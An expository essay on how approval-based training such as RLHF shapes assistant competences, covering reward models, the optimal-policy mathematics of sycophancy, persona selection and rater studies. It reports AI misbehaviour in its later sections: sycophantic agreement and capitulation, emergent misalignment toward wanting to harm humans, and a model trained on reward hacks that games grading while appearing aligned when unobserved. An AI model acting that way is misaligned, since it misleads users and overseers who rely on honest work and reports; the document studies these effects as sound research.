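# What Competences Approval-Based Training Gives AI Assistants

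## Training on human approval, and what competence means

Approval-based training turns a language model into an assistant by rewarding its answers according to how much people, or a model of people's preferences, approve of them. The standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first tried on simulated robots and Atari games and applied to language models in 2019. The method is attractive because people can often judge what they cannot specify. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives the example that most people can pick the better of two backflips, but hardly anyone could write the formula for a good one.

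The answers that raters approve of are usually correct, but a rater may also prefer an answer because it is fluent, friendly or close to what the rater already believed. Training on such preferences can therefore strengthen an assistant's ability to do a task, its ability to win approval, or both. It is hard to tell which ability has improved, because on most ordinary requests the same answer does the task well and wins approval.

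Suppose a user pastes an essay into an assistant, says they are proud of it and asks for a review. The essay argues that a new library reduced youth crime in a town. It is well written, but its only evidence is that crime fell in the year after the library opened, which could also have happened if crime was falling everywhere. A useful review would point this out, even if leaving it out might please the user more.

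### From text predictor to assistant

Approval-based training starts with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. Developers train it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given Lambert's example prompt, "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B writes George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Given the library essay, a base model might write a review, another paragraph of the essay, or the next post in an imaginary forum thread.

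Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this down by training the model to imitate example answers written by people. InstructGPT, an OpenAI system, set the pattern for later assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as "labelers" and used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. If the examples include reviews of essays, the model will respond to the library essay with a review. But SFT treats every example as right, and nothing in the data marks one review as better than another.

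That information comes from comparisons, in which the fine-tuned model generates several reviews of the same essay and a labeler ranks them. Suppose review A calls the essay compelling and suggests two changes of wording, while review B praises the prose and then explains that the fall in crime may have had other causes. The rest of the training is based on choices like the one the labeler makes between A and B. At OpenAI, labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Any two labelers agreed about 73% of the time.

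The labeler didn't write the prompt and has to guess from it what the writer wants, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. When the criteria conflicted, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness during training and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A labeler who took "helpful" to mean "encouraging" could have chosen review A of the essay in good faith.

People cannot rank every answer that a model produces over a long training run, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. To connect these numbers to choices, RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model, which *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) lists under its longer name, Bradley-Terry-Luce:

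P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If reviews A and B have equal scores, the probability that a labeler prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a high score means that an answer would probably beat its rivals, though all the answers, including that one, may be poor. The formula also leaves out the labelers' reasons. If most labelers pick A, it gets the higher score whether they found the criticism in B mistaken, unkind or too long. The OpenAI reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data about 72% of the time, and the choices of other labelers about 70% of the time.

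The last stage trains the assistant itself. The assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads these answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the algorithm and 31,000 prompts without human labels.

Developers add a penalty for drifting from the SFT model, which is where this stage of training starts. At each token, the training compares the probabilities that the current model and the SFT model assign, and subtracts an amount from the reward that grows as the two diverge. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and a coefficient sets its weight. Developers use it because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments, and is least reliable on answers unlike those they ranked. For example, a review made up entirely of superlatives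 might score very well, but the SFT model would almost never have written it, so the penalty for it would be large. Because the penalty discourages any departure from the SFT model, it also preserves that model's habits, good or bad.

### Other ways to supply the reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the comparisons and drops the separate reward model. The trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact mathematical solution, which DPO uses to train the assistant directly. Relative to the starting model, the preferred review becomes more probable and the rejected one less so. Lambert, who has built several open models this way, estimates that DPO achieves 80% or more of what the full procedure does, at far lower cost. The difference between the methods isn't essential for the essay, because the labeler's choice between A and B is still the signal.

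With AI feedback, another language model compares the answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a version in which developers write a "constitution", a list of principles that the judging model applies to pairs of answers. If a principle required reviews to mention serious flaws in an argument, review B should win. The same paper cites a 2024 comparison in which human evaluators had no significant preference between models trained on AI feedback and models trained on human feedback, for summaries and helpful dialogue. This is good evidence that AI judges can reproduce human approval, but weaker evidence about quality, because the comparison also measured approval.

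Verifiable rewards do not use human approval. A program checks the result, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and the check determines the reward. No such program exists for the review of an essay. A program could do little more than count the words or confirm that the quotations occur in the essay. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which is about automated essay feedback, argues that no single yes-or-no rule captures the quality of feedback, and that preference judgments are subjective and invite reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It proposes a rubric, a weighted list of items that a review either satisfies or does not. One item could be "identifies the missing comparison with other towns". Rubrics make the standard explicit, but a language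 model usually decides whether a review meets each item, so much depends on how good that judge is, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes.

Current assistants combine these signals. The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, is public. By Lambert's rough figures, it used a million instruction examples, a million preference comparisons and about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. He writes that computing effort has generally shifted towards verifiable rewards since then, while human preferences are still in use but evolving more slowly, and that much of the "human" feedback now comes from AI. The commercial developers disclose less. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 mentions data from users and human trainers, and reinforcement learning that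 trains the model to reason before it answers. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues remark in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that companies seldom publish the whole procedure because they want to keep a competitive edge. So if a 2026 assistant reviews the library essay well or badly, we cannot tell from its behaviour alone which part of the training was responsible.

### Competence and performance

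To ask which abilities training has strengthened, we need to distinguish an ability from its display. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in linguistics in 1965. As *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) summarizes it, competence is a speaker's idealized knowledge of a language's grammar, and performance is the speaker's actual use of the language, under all the constraints that involves. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported, so they seem to know about gravity but lack motor control.

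"Knowledge" is an awkward word for a language model. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, avoid it by distinguishing performance from competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. In their example, one student passes by cheating, without having the competence, while another knows the material but fails because of nerves.

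Each student illustrates an easy mistake to make about an assistant. Finding the gap in the library essay doesn't show that an assistant can evaluate causal arguments. Essays on crime statistics may attract the remark that correlation is not causation so often that the model would have made it about a sound essay too. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a correct test answer could just as well come from memorized test items or surface regularities as from the ability being tested.

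The opposite error is to conclude from a model's failure that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers often make this error, because they apply the distinction between competence and performance to a model's successes but forget it for its failures. They discuss a grammar experiment by Hu and Frank, which asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence. Models often did worse on this question than when the researchers checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability, because having to answer a question made the task harder. A model can also fail because it does too little computation before answering, or because of interference, where one learned mechanism disrupts another that would have solved the problem.

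Interference matters particularly for approval-based training. Suppose the assistant praises the library essay and never mentions the gap. It may be unable to detect the gap, or the network may detect it while a habit of encouragement reinforced by training keeps the criticism out of the review. The user receives the same text in either case, but the remedies differ, and so does the effect of training on the model's competence.

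Some researchers think this kind of training adds little competence. *LIMA* (2023), which Lambert quotes, argues that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later stages teach it the format for talking to users. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) found something similar in the narrower domain of language. Linguistic competence, as measured inside the network, barely differed between base models and their chat versions, although the chat versions performed better on language tasks. Lambert thinks the base model limits what later training can achieve, but he leaves open whether very long reinforcement learning runs teach new abilities. So "strengthening" a competence can mean creating a capacity or making an existing one show up more reliably, a distinction that matters for explaining the effect even if it may not matter to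 users.

### Principled and heuristic competence

Two assistants can both be good at reviewing essays, but in different ways. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) suggests a way to describe the difference. It treats performance on a linguistic task as competent when it is caused by the properties that matter to the task and does not vary with other properties. Extending this idea to skills in general gives a scale from principled to heuristic competence. Principled competence follows the considerations that make an answer right, so it survives changes in irrelevant cues. Heuristic competence relies on cues that usually accompany good or approved answers, and it fails when those cues don't match the answer's quality.

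Heuristic competence is real competence of a sort. Fluent, well-organized essays do tend to contain better arguments, so a reviewer that judged by fluency alone would often be right. The weakness appears only with an essay like the one about the library. The basic test is therefore to change one thing at a time. Replacing "I am proud of this" with "a stranger wrote this", while leaving the essay as it is, should not change the verdict on the argument. Keeping the statement of pride but adding figures from comparable towns without a new library, where crime did not fall, should improve the verdict. An assistant that reacts to the first change and ignores the second is relying on the cue.

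Most skills will lie somewhere between the two extremes. An assistant assessing a piece of writing might disregard the author's pride in it but still be swayed by elegant prose. A single network can even contain both kinds of solution to the same problem. Millière and Rathkopf cite work on small models in which a general algorithm for addition ran alongside a more limited one that could interfere with it. They also caution that a principled method need not be a human one. A general procedure for addition counts as competence however strange it looks to a person, whereas a table of memorized sums does not.

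The writer's pride is a good reason to word the review carefully. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues against taking human preferences as the target for AI, distinguishes adapting the presentation from changing the answer. Sycophancy falls in the second category. It means agreeing with, flattering or giving way to the user when the merits do not warrant it. A warm review that states the gap is not sycophantic, and neither is praise for an essay that deserves it. If the assistant states the gap and then withdraws the point because the writer objects without offering a new argument, it is capitulating. Capitulation is the form of sycophancy in which an assistant drops an answer it has already given.

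*Position* calls sycophancy the strongest evidence that preference data is a poor target for competence. Sycophancy does count against the target, because a signal that rewards unwarranted agreement measures something besides merit. But it does not establish how much of what assistants learn from the signal is unrelated to merit. The same training could make a model sycophantic about essays and better at following complicated instructions.

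The abilities therefore need separate treatment. Six are plausible candidates for what approval strengthens, and the library essay calls on all of them.

| Competence | A review that follows the merits | A review that follows the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Covers what the author asked about, at the length they wanted | Has the headings and bullet points of a thorough review |
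| Conversational tact | Acknowledges the pride and words the criticism so that the author can use it | Puts praise in place of the criticism |
| Factual accuracy | States correctly what the crime figures support | Repeats the essay's claim because the author believes it |
| Calibrated confidence | Is firm that a comparison is missing, tentative about why crime fell | Keeps the same assured tone throughout |
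| Persuasion | Offers the author a reason that bears on the argument | Wins assent by fluency, length or flattery |
| Moral judgement | Weighs whether the essay is fair to the teenagers it describes | Adopts the author's attitude, or adds a stock caution |

These competences differ in how far anyone can check them without relying on approval. Facts can be checked against an outside standard. So can confidence, which is calibrated when claims made with 80% confidence turn out true about 80% of the time. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* points out that neither Constitutional AI (the original form of AI feedback from written principles) nor the safety-oriented variants of RLHF it reviews explicitly reward calibration. Tact depends partly on how the person addressed reacts, so approval is a more direct measure of it. Persuasion is harder to check independently because winning someone's assent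 is already a kind of approval, and a reward for it need not depend on whether the conclusion is true. Moral judgement has no agreed set of correct answers, so tests of it have to examine whether a verdict changes with the morally relevant facts of a case or with its wording.

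## What theory predicts an approval signal will strengthen

During RLHF, the reward model pushes the assistant towards answers that score well, while the KL penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. This trade-off has an exact solution, so we can calculate which tendencies training should strengthen and by how much. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, ICML 2026) does this for agreement with a user's false claim. Its central result also holds for accuracy, length, a confident tone or any other measurable feature of an answer.

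### The optimal policy

Let π0(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) the probability after training. The starting model is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning, although papers in this area often call it the "base policy". For each prompt, training tries to maximize

average reward under π − (1/β) × KL(π, π0)

where KL(π, π0) is the average of log(π/π0) over answers drawn from π. The number β is the optimization pressure. If it is small, any departure from the starting model costs a lot, and the answers barely change. If it is large, reward dominates. (Many other papers use β for the weight of the penalty, which here is 1/β.)

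To find the best π, multiply each starting probability by exp(β × reward), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) × exp(β r(x,y)) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms gives r = (1/β) × [log(π*/π0) + log Z]. If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, it becomes

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π, π*)

Training cannot change the first term. The second is a penalty for differing from π*, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy.

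Suppose a user gets the date of a minor battle wrong, and the starting model endorses the wrong date in 30% of its answers. If every answer that agrees earns 0.2 more reward than every answer that corrects the user, the formula multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(β × 0.2), which is about 2.7 at β = 5. The odds rise from 0.43 to 1.16, and the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to about 54%. If the user instead gets the year the Second World War ended wrong, and the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward difference and β raise that share to about 2.7%.

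| Optimization pressure | Wrong date of a minor battle endorsed | Wrong year for the end of the war endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% |
| β = 1 | 34% | 1.2% |
| β = 5 | 54% | 2.7% |
| β = 20 | 96% | 36% |

Firm prior knowledge protects an answer because training can only multiply the existing odds of agreement. In percentage points, the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting share of agreement. This product is 0.21 for the battle and about 0.01 for the war. The protection is limited, as the last row of the table shows, because enough pressure will make agreement likely from any starting probability above zero.

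The reward advantage of 0.2 in this example is small. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model would learn it from labelers who chose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. A nearly even split among labelers can thus produce a large change in behaviour. The size of that change depends on β, which can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

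### When training increases agreement

Real agreeing answers do not all have the same reward, and neither do real corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove a general result for this case. If we score each answer 1 when it agrees with the false claim and 0 when it does not, then

change in agreement = Cov(agreement, exp(β r)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So training increases agreement exactly when the answers that agree also tend to have high exponential weights. Under weak optimization this reduces to a comparison of averages, which the paper calls the mean-gap condition: agreement grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

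As optimization pressure increases, average scores become a poor guide to which tendency training will strengthen, because the exponential gives more and more weight to the highest scores. The paper constructs a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, most corrections score 0 and a few excellent corrections score much higher. If 10% of corrections score 3, for example, the average correction scores only 0.3, and weak training (β = 0.5) raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 34%. At β = 2, the excellent corrections outweigh the other answers, and the share of agreeing answers is only 7%. Strong training can also increase agreement when corrections score higher on average, if a few very appealing sycophantic answers have the top scores.

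Developers can also use a reward model without further training, through best-of-N selection, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. This multiplies an answer's starting probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. With N = 16, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, while an answer at the median is almost never selected. Agreement grows when agreeing answers are overrepresented near the top of the ranking, regardless of how far ahead their scores are. Ties aside, the formula is exact for the procedure developers run, whereas π* is an ideal that training algorithms only approach.

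### From raters' choices to a biased reward

Optimization amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create it. If a verifiable reward favours agreement with false claims, someone probably wrote the check badly, but a reward model that favours it may have learned exactly what its labelers preferred.

Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false claim and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, and average these over pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, this average equals the mean reward gap between agreement and correction (Theorem 4). A positive average means weak optimization will increase sycophancy.

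Under the mean-gap condition, training can reduce agreement even when raters prefer it in most pairs. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers are subtle, and raters choose them over a correction 60% of the time. The tenth is crude flattery, which raters choose only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the subtle answers and −4.6 for the crude one, so the average is about −0.09 and training should reduce agreement.

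Punishing obvious flattery reduces overall sycophancy only when optimization pressure is very weak. With these invented rewards, the optimal policy raises the share of agreement from 30% to 37% at β = 1 and to 75% at β = 5. Crude flattery disappears, but subtle agreement grows by more than flattery shrinks. Raters who punish obvious flattery could therefore end up with an assistant that is more sycophantic overall, in ways that are harder to notice.

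Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. For example, people might favour A over B and B over C by margins that do not add up to their preference for A over C. Theorem 5 shows that if all the probabilities on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted model's average error on them is ε, the reward gap is at least the raters' average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.2 and an average error of two percentage points, the allowance ε/(δ(1 − δ)) is 0.125, roughly the log-odds of a 53% preference. Any larger average bias is certain to appear in the reward. Some allowance for error is unavoidable, because the paper gives a four-answer example in which the raters' average favours agreement but the fitted reward favours disagreement.

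The paper offers two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An agreeing answer can seem more supportive, even to a rater who knows it is wrong, or the rater may share the user's mistake and think the answer is correct. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, though the paper states this only as a conjecture and does not test it. InstructGPT's labelers rated answers to prompts that others had written, whereas a user who clicks a thumbs-up button is rating a reply to their own message.

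The same mathematics yields a remedy. Theorem 6 finds the policy closest to π* that does not agree with false claims more often than the starting model did. Developers could reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt with a false claim, where

λ = (1/β) × log(m1/m0), or zero if that is negative

and m1 and m0 are the average values of exp(β r) among agreeing and correcting answers. In the example of the battle, λ is exactly 0.2. The penalty cancels the reward advantage and the rate of agreement stays at 30%. So this correction prevents training from making sycophancy worse, but it leaves whatever sycophancy was already there.

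The penalty also requires a detector that can tell when a user's claim is false and when an answer endorses it. According to the paper, endorsement is often implicit, and optimizing against an imperfect detector can lead the model to exploit the detector's errors. Optimization pressure may also shift to a related cue, an effect known as reward bias substitution.

### Tests on public reward models

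Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour agreement. They took factual questions from existing benchmarks, mainly TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In others the user challenged an answer the assistant had already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user's position and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128.

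The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the correcting answers did on the rest. The first proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar across the three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. Training an assistant with any one of these reward models should therefore make it more truthful on some questions and more sycophantic on others.

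The paper tests this by splitting the prompts according to the direction of the tilt and running best-of-N selection on a different model's answers. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The test is not fully independent, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. It mainly shows that a tilt measured on staged answers carries over to answers that another model gives spontaneously. The paper also finds that a Llama 3 model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

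The 30–40% figure has a confound. The instruction for agreeing answers told the model never to admit that the user might be wrong, which probably made those answers more encouraging and less hedged. A reward model that gave higher scores to an assured tone would then appear to reward agreement. The paper notes this problem but does not control for length or sentiment. A few of the prompts are also odd choices for measuring sycophancy. One asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, a question with no factually wrong answer.

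### What reweighting does to a skill

According to the formula, ideal training reweights answers that the starting model could already give. An answer with zero probability stays at zero, and two answers with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio. If the starting model points out the missing comparison in 1% of its reviews of the library essay, and labelers like those reviews, training can make it do so regularly. No amount of reward will help if the starting model never points it out. In this ideal case, approval makes existing abilities more reliable but creates no new ones, which agrees with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim about pretraining in *LIMA*.

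The factor p(1 − p) suggests which features will change most. Tone, length and layout vary freely from one answer to the next, so a consistent preference among labelers can change them a lot. Accuracy on facts the model almost always gets right can change only a little. We should therefore expect approval to affect presentation strongly, and to affect accuracy mostly on questions that the starting model answers inconsistently. It is also easiest to talk the model out of a correct answer on those questions.

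But the formula does not distinguish principled skills from heuristic ones, because it treats each prompt as a separate problem with its own set of answers. The two kinds of competence differ in how behaviour carries over from one prompt to another, for instance from an essay by a proud author to the same essay by a stranger. Two assistants that give identical answers on the training prompts receive identical rewards, even if one judges essays by their argument and the other by their prose.

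In real training, unlike the ideal case, one network answers all prompts, so an update that increases agreement about obscure battles also changes the parameters behind the answer about the Second World War. The worked example, where 1% became only 2.7%, assumes no such spillover. Sharing parameters can also help, because a habit of checking claims that is rewarded on one topic may spread to others.

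Developers may also repeat the process, with the trained model as the new starting point. Each round at β = 5 multiplies the odds in the example by 2.7. After five rounds, the probability of the error about the war has risen from 1% to 60%. The KL penalty in each round limits only how far the model moves from where that round began.

Exploration is the third departure, since an algorithm such as PPO learns only from answers that the current model produces. The formula includes even very rare answers, but no reward can reinforce an answer that never turns up during training. Gradual training can still reach answers that were once practically impossible. A model that gets each step of a twenty-step proof right half the time would complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. Strictly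 speaking, this is still reweighting, but a user would call it a new ability.

Shapira and colleagues say that further approximations, including finite data and limited model capacity, could change the predicted effects. The theory therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

### Selecting a character

A different theory deals directly with how training on one prompt affects responses to another. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, proposes that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many kinds of characters, because predicting text requires modelling the people who write it and appear in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, "the Assistant", whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. The paper does not present the idea, which goes back to at least 2022,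 as new.

Under this theory, training the Assistant on an example makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. In its strictest form, the theory treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, with training examples as evidence about which character is speaking. The optimal policy has the same structure as Bayes' rule, in which a starting probability is multiplied by a weight and then normalized, but in this theory the weight applies to characters instead of single answers.

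To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the starting model assigns a 70% probability to the reviewer of the library essay being a candid critic and 30% to the reviewer being a flatterer. The critic would praise a flawed essay 10% of the time, and the flatterer 90%. If one rewarded review full of praise is taken as evidence of which reviewer is writing, the probability of the flatterer rises to 79%. The expected rate of undeserved praise then rises from 34% to 74%, for business plans and poems as well as essays. Under the optimal policy, a reward for praising one essay would change only the reviews of that essay.

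Some experiments show effects of this sort. A model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained another model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world, an effect called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely than average to be malicious. If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broader misbehaviour does not appear, presumably because following such a request is not evidence of malice. By the same logic, rewarding encouragement when a writer has asked for it should do less damage than rewarding it when the writer has asked for a review.

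The paper also cites behaviour that developers had no obvious reason to reward in post-training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology" when explaining why people crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These remarks make sense if the models are drawing on human characters.

Their remaining evidence is that post-trained models largely reuse the representations formed in pretraining. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature that was active on text in which people behave sycophantically. Injecting it made the Assistant sycophantic. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for character traits from early pretraining checkpoints and found that they still steered the finished model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that base models encode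 emotion as well as instruction-tuned models do.

These results support the idea that training reuses old material, but they don't show that pretraining determines the outcome. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained models towards a desired persona from the first token. At the end of pretraining, these models scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against 49.3% for ordinary models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of their advantage appeared only after post-training.

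### Doubts about the persona account

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their model is. One of their experiments fits poorly with the strict version, in which the model is purely a predictor and plays the Assistant only when the Assistant is speaking. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model prefers and one it avoids, and asked the model to continue the user's text. It wrote the outcome leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Over many variants, its base model stayed close to 50%. A pure predictor should not bias the user's coin flip. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over when the model writes as someone else, but the model could also have acquired preferences of its own.

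Post-trained models contain some features absent from the base model, under 1% of the total in one study. Reused features may be easier to interpret with current methods, which would make the evidence for reuse look stronger than it is. The evidence is mixed on whether post-training only elicits abilities the base model already had. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining. But Donoway and colleagues (2025) trained small models on difficult chess puzzles, and the models seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

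A commenter on the LessWrong version of *the persona selection model* raised a more basic objection, that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who know no better, the commenter argued, so a model that stayed benign would also have fit the theory. Someone, apparently a co-author, replied that the training examples were blatant, and estimated that about a sixth of them gave every user full access to a file without being asked to. The replier added that the theory predicts a rise in malice relative to the original model, not a high absolute rate. The commenter conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away, but still wanted predictions made in advance. That seems right, because the theory depends on judging which characters an answer suggests, which is easy to do well once the result is known.

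### Learning to seek reward

On a rival view, strong optimization builds reward-seeking skills that don't belong to any character from pretraining. Marks and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model trained to maximize user engagement might learn to switch between characters until it finds one that keeps the user talking. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters had that goal. *AI 2027*, a scenario quoted in the LessWrong discussion, goes further and imagines long training on tasks gradually distorting the Assistant until words such as "honest" no longer mean what they did.

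A comment on *physics of rl toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* gives a reason to expect reward-seeking. Training on many different tasks favours habits that increase reward on all of them, provided that what the model learns on one task transfers to the rest. Working out what the rater would like to read helps with essays, medical questions and code, while knowing about crime statistics helps with the library essay and little else. A model that reasons explicitly about reward may also improve faster, because it tries more promising strategies.

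Some evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *rl creates split personas*. Researchers trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The model then did whatever it expected to score well on the task, even if this was harmful or deceptive. It appeared aligned when nothing suggested grading, and it showed no signs of emergent misalignment.

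This is hard to reconcile with the simplest persona account, in which rewarding cheating should produce a model that cheats in all settings, as training on insecure code apparently did. It fits better with the model having learned a skill tied to cues about grading. A defender of the persona account could say that the model learned separate characters for separate situations, but a theory that flexible rules out very little. The reader who quoted the experiment said they were unsure what the persona model would have predicted beforehand. The experiment rewarded hacks on purpose, so it doesn't show how often ordinary approval-based training has this effect. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that training can readily select traits such as helpfulness, but regards persona theory as an incomplete account of how AI behaves.

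If approval does teach a general skill at reading raters, the assistant will adapt its review to the reader rather than follow a crude heuristic. It would mention the missing comparison to a reader who seemed likely to value the point and leave it out for one who did not. Changing a single cue in the essay might not reveal this skill. A better test would keep the essay fixed and vary what the assistant can infer about the person judging the review.

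### What theory leaves to measurement

All of these arguments take the reward as given, and their predictions are very sensitive to it. In the battle example, at β = 5, the share of agreeing answers would rise from 30% to 34% if labelers chose the agreeing answer 51% of the time, and to 90% if they chose it 65% of the time. We can't derive the actual rate from theory, so it has to come from studies of real raters.

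Theory also cannot predict which cues a particular reward model has learned. Suppose labelers mostly preferred reviews that were warm, long and free of criticism, and that these qualities nearly always occurred together. A reward model that rewarded warmth and one that penalized criticism would predict the labelers' choices about equally well. But the first could still give a high score to a kind review that explains what is wrong with the library essay, while the second would give it a lower score.

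## What raters and reward models favour

Researchers can find out what an approval signal favours by looking for patterns in raters' choices, such as whether longer answers tend to win, or by comparing a reward model's scores for two versions of the same answer. Both methods require few resources because neither involves training an assistant.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used the first method to ask whether raters reward agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the better answer of each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature f got the value +1, 0 or −1, and a logistic regression estimated its weight w:

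P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w1 f1 + … + w23 f23)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference in reward. It predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out data. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset predicted about 72%.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. If matching added the full six points, a matching answer would win 56% of the time, equivalent to a reward advantage of 0.24. That is slightly more than the 0.2 assumed in the example of the battle. However, this feature covers more than sycophancy, since an answer that respects a user's stated tastes also matches their preferences. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

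A second experiment compared agreeing answers with truthful ones. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote a prompt for each, in which a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. One answer only corrected the user, another also explained the error, and a third agreed with the user. The agreeing answer was unusually persuasive because a reward model had selected it from 4,096 attempts.

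The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, scored the agreeing answer higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. The two answers also differed in detail and polish, so the result may reflect a preference for explanation. Comparing the agreeing answer with the explained correction is fairer. The explained correction usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

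Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, and they too did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and did not necessarily hold the misconception themselves, so the experiment measures whether an outsider can recognize a persuasive falsehood, not whether people enjoy agreement. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) complain in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy generally neglects how people perceive the answers. In studies that address this more directly, chatbot users do tend to prefer affirming answers.

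### Changing one cue at a time

Regression cannot easily separate the effects of features that occur together. If flattering answers are usually also long, it may attribute the effect of length to flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using pairs of answers that differ mainly in one cue. A language model rewrote an answer to add the cue, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

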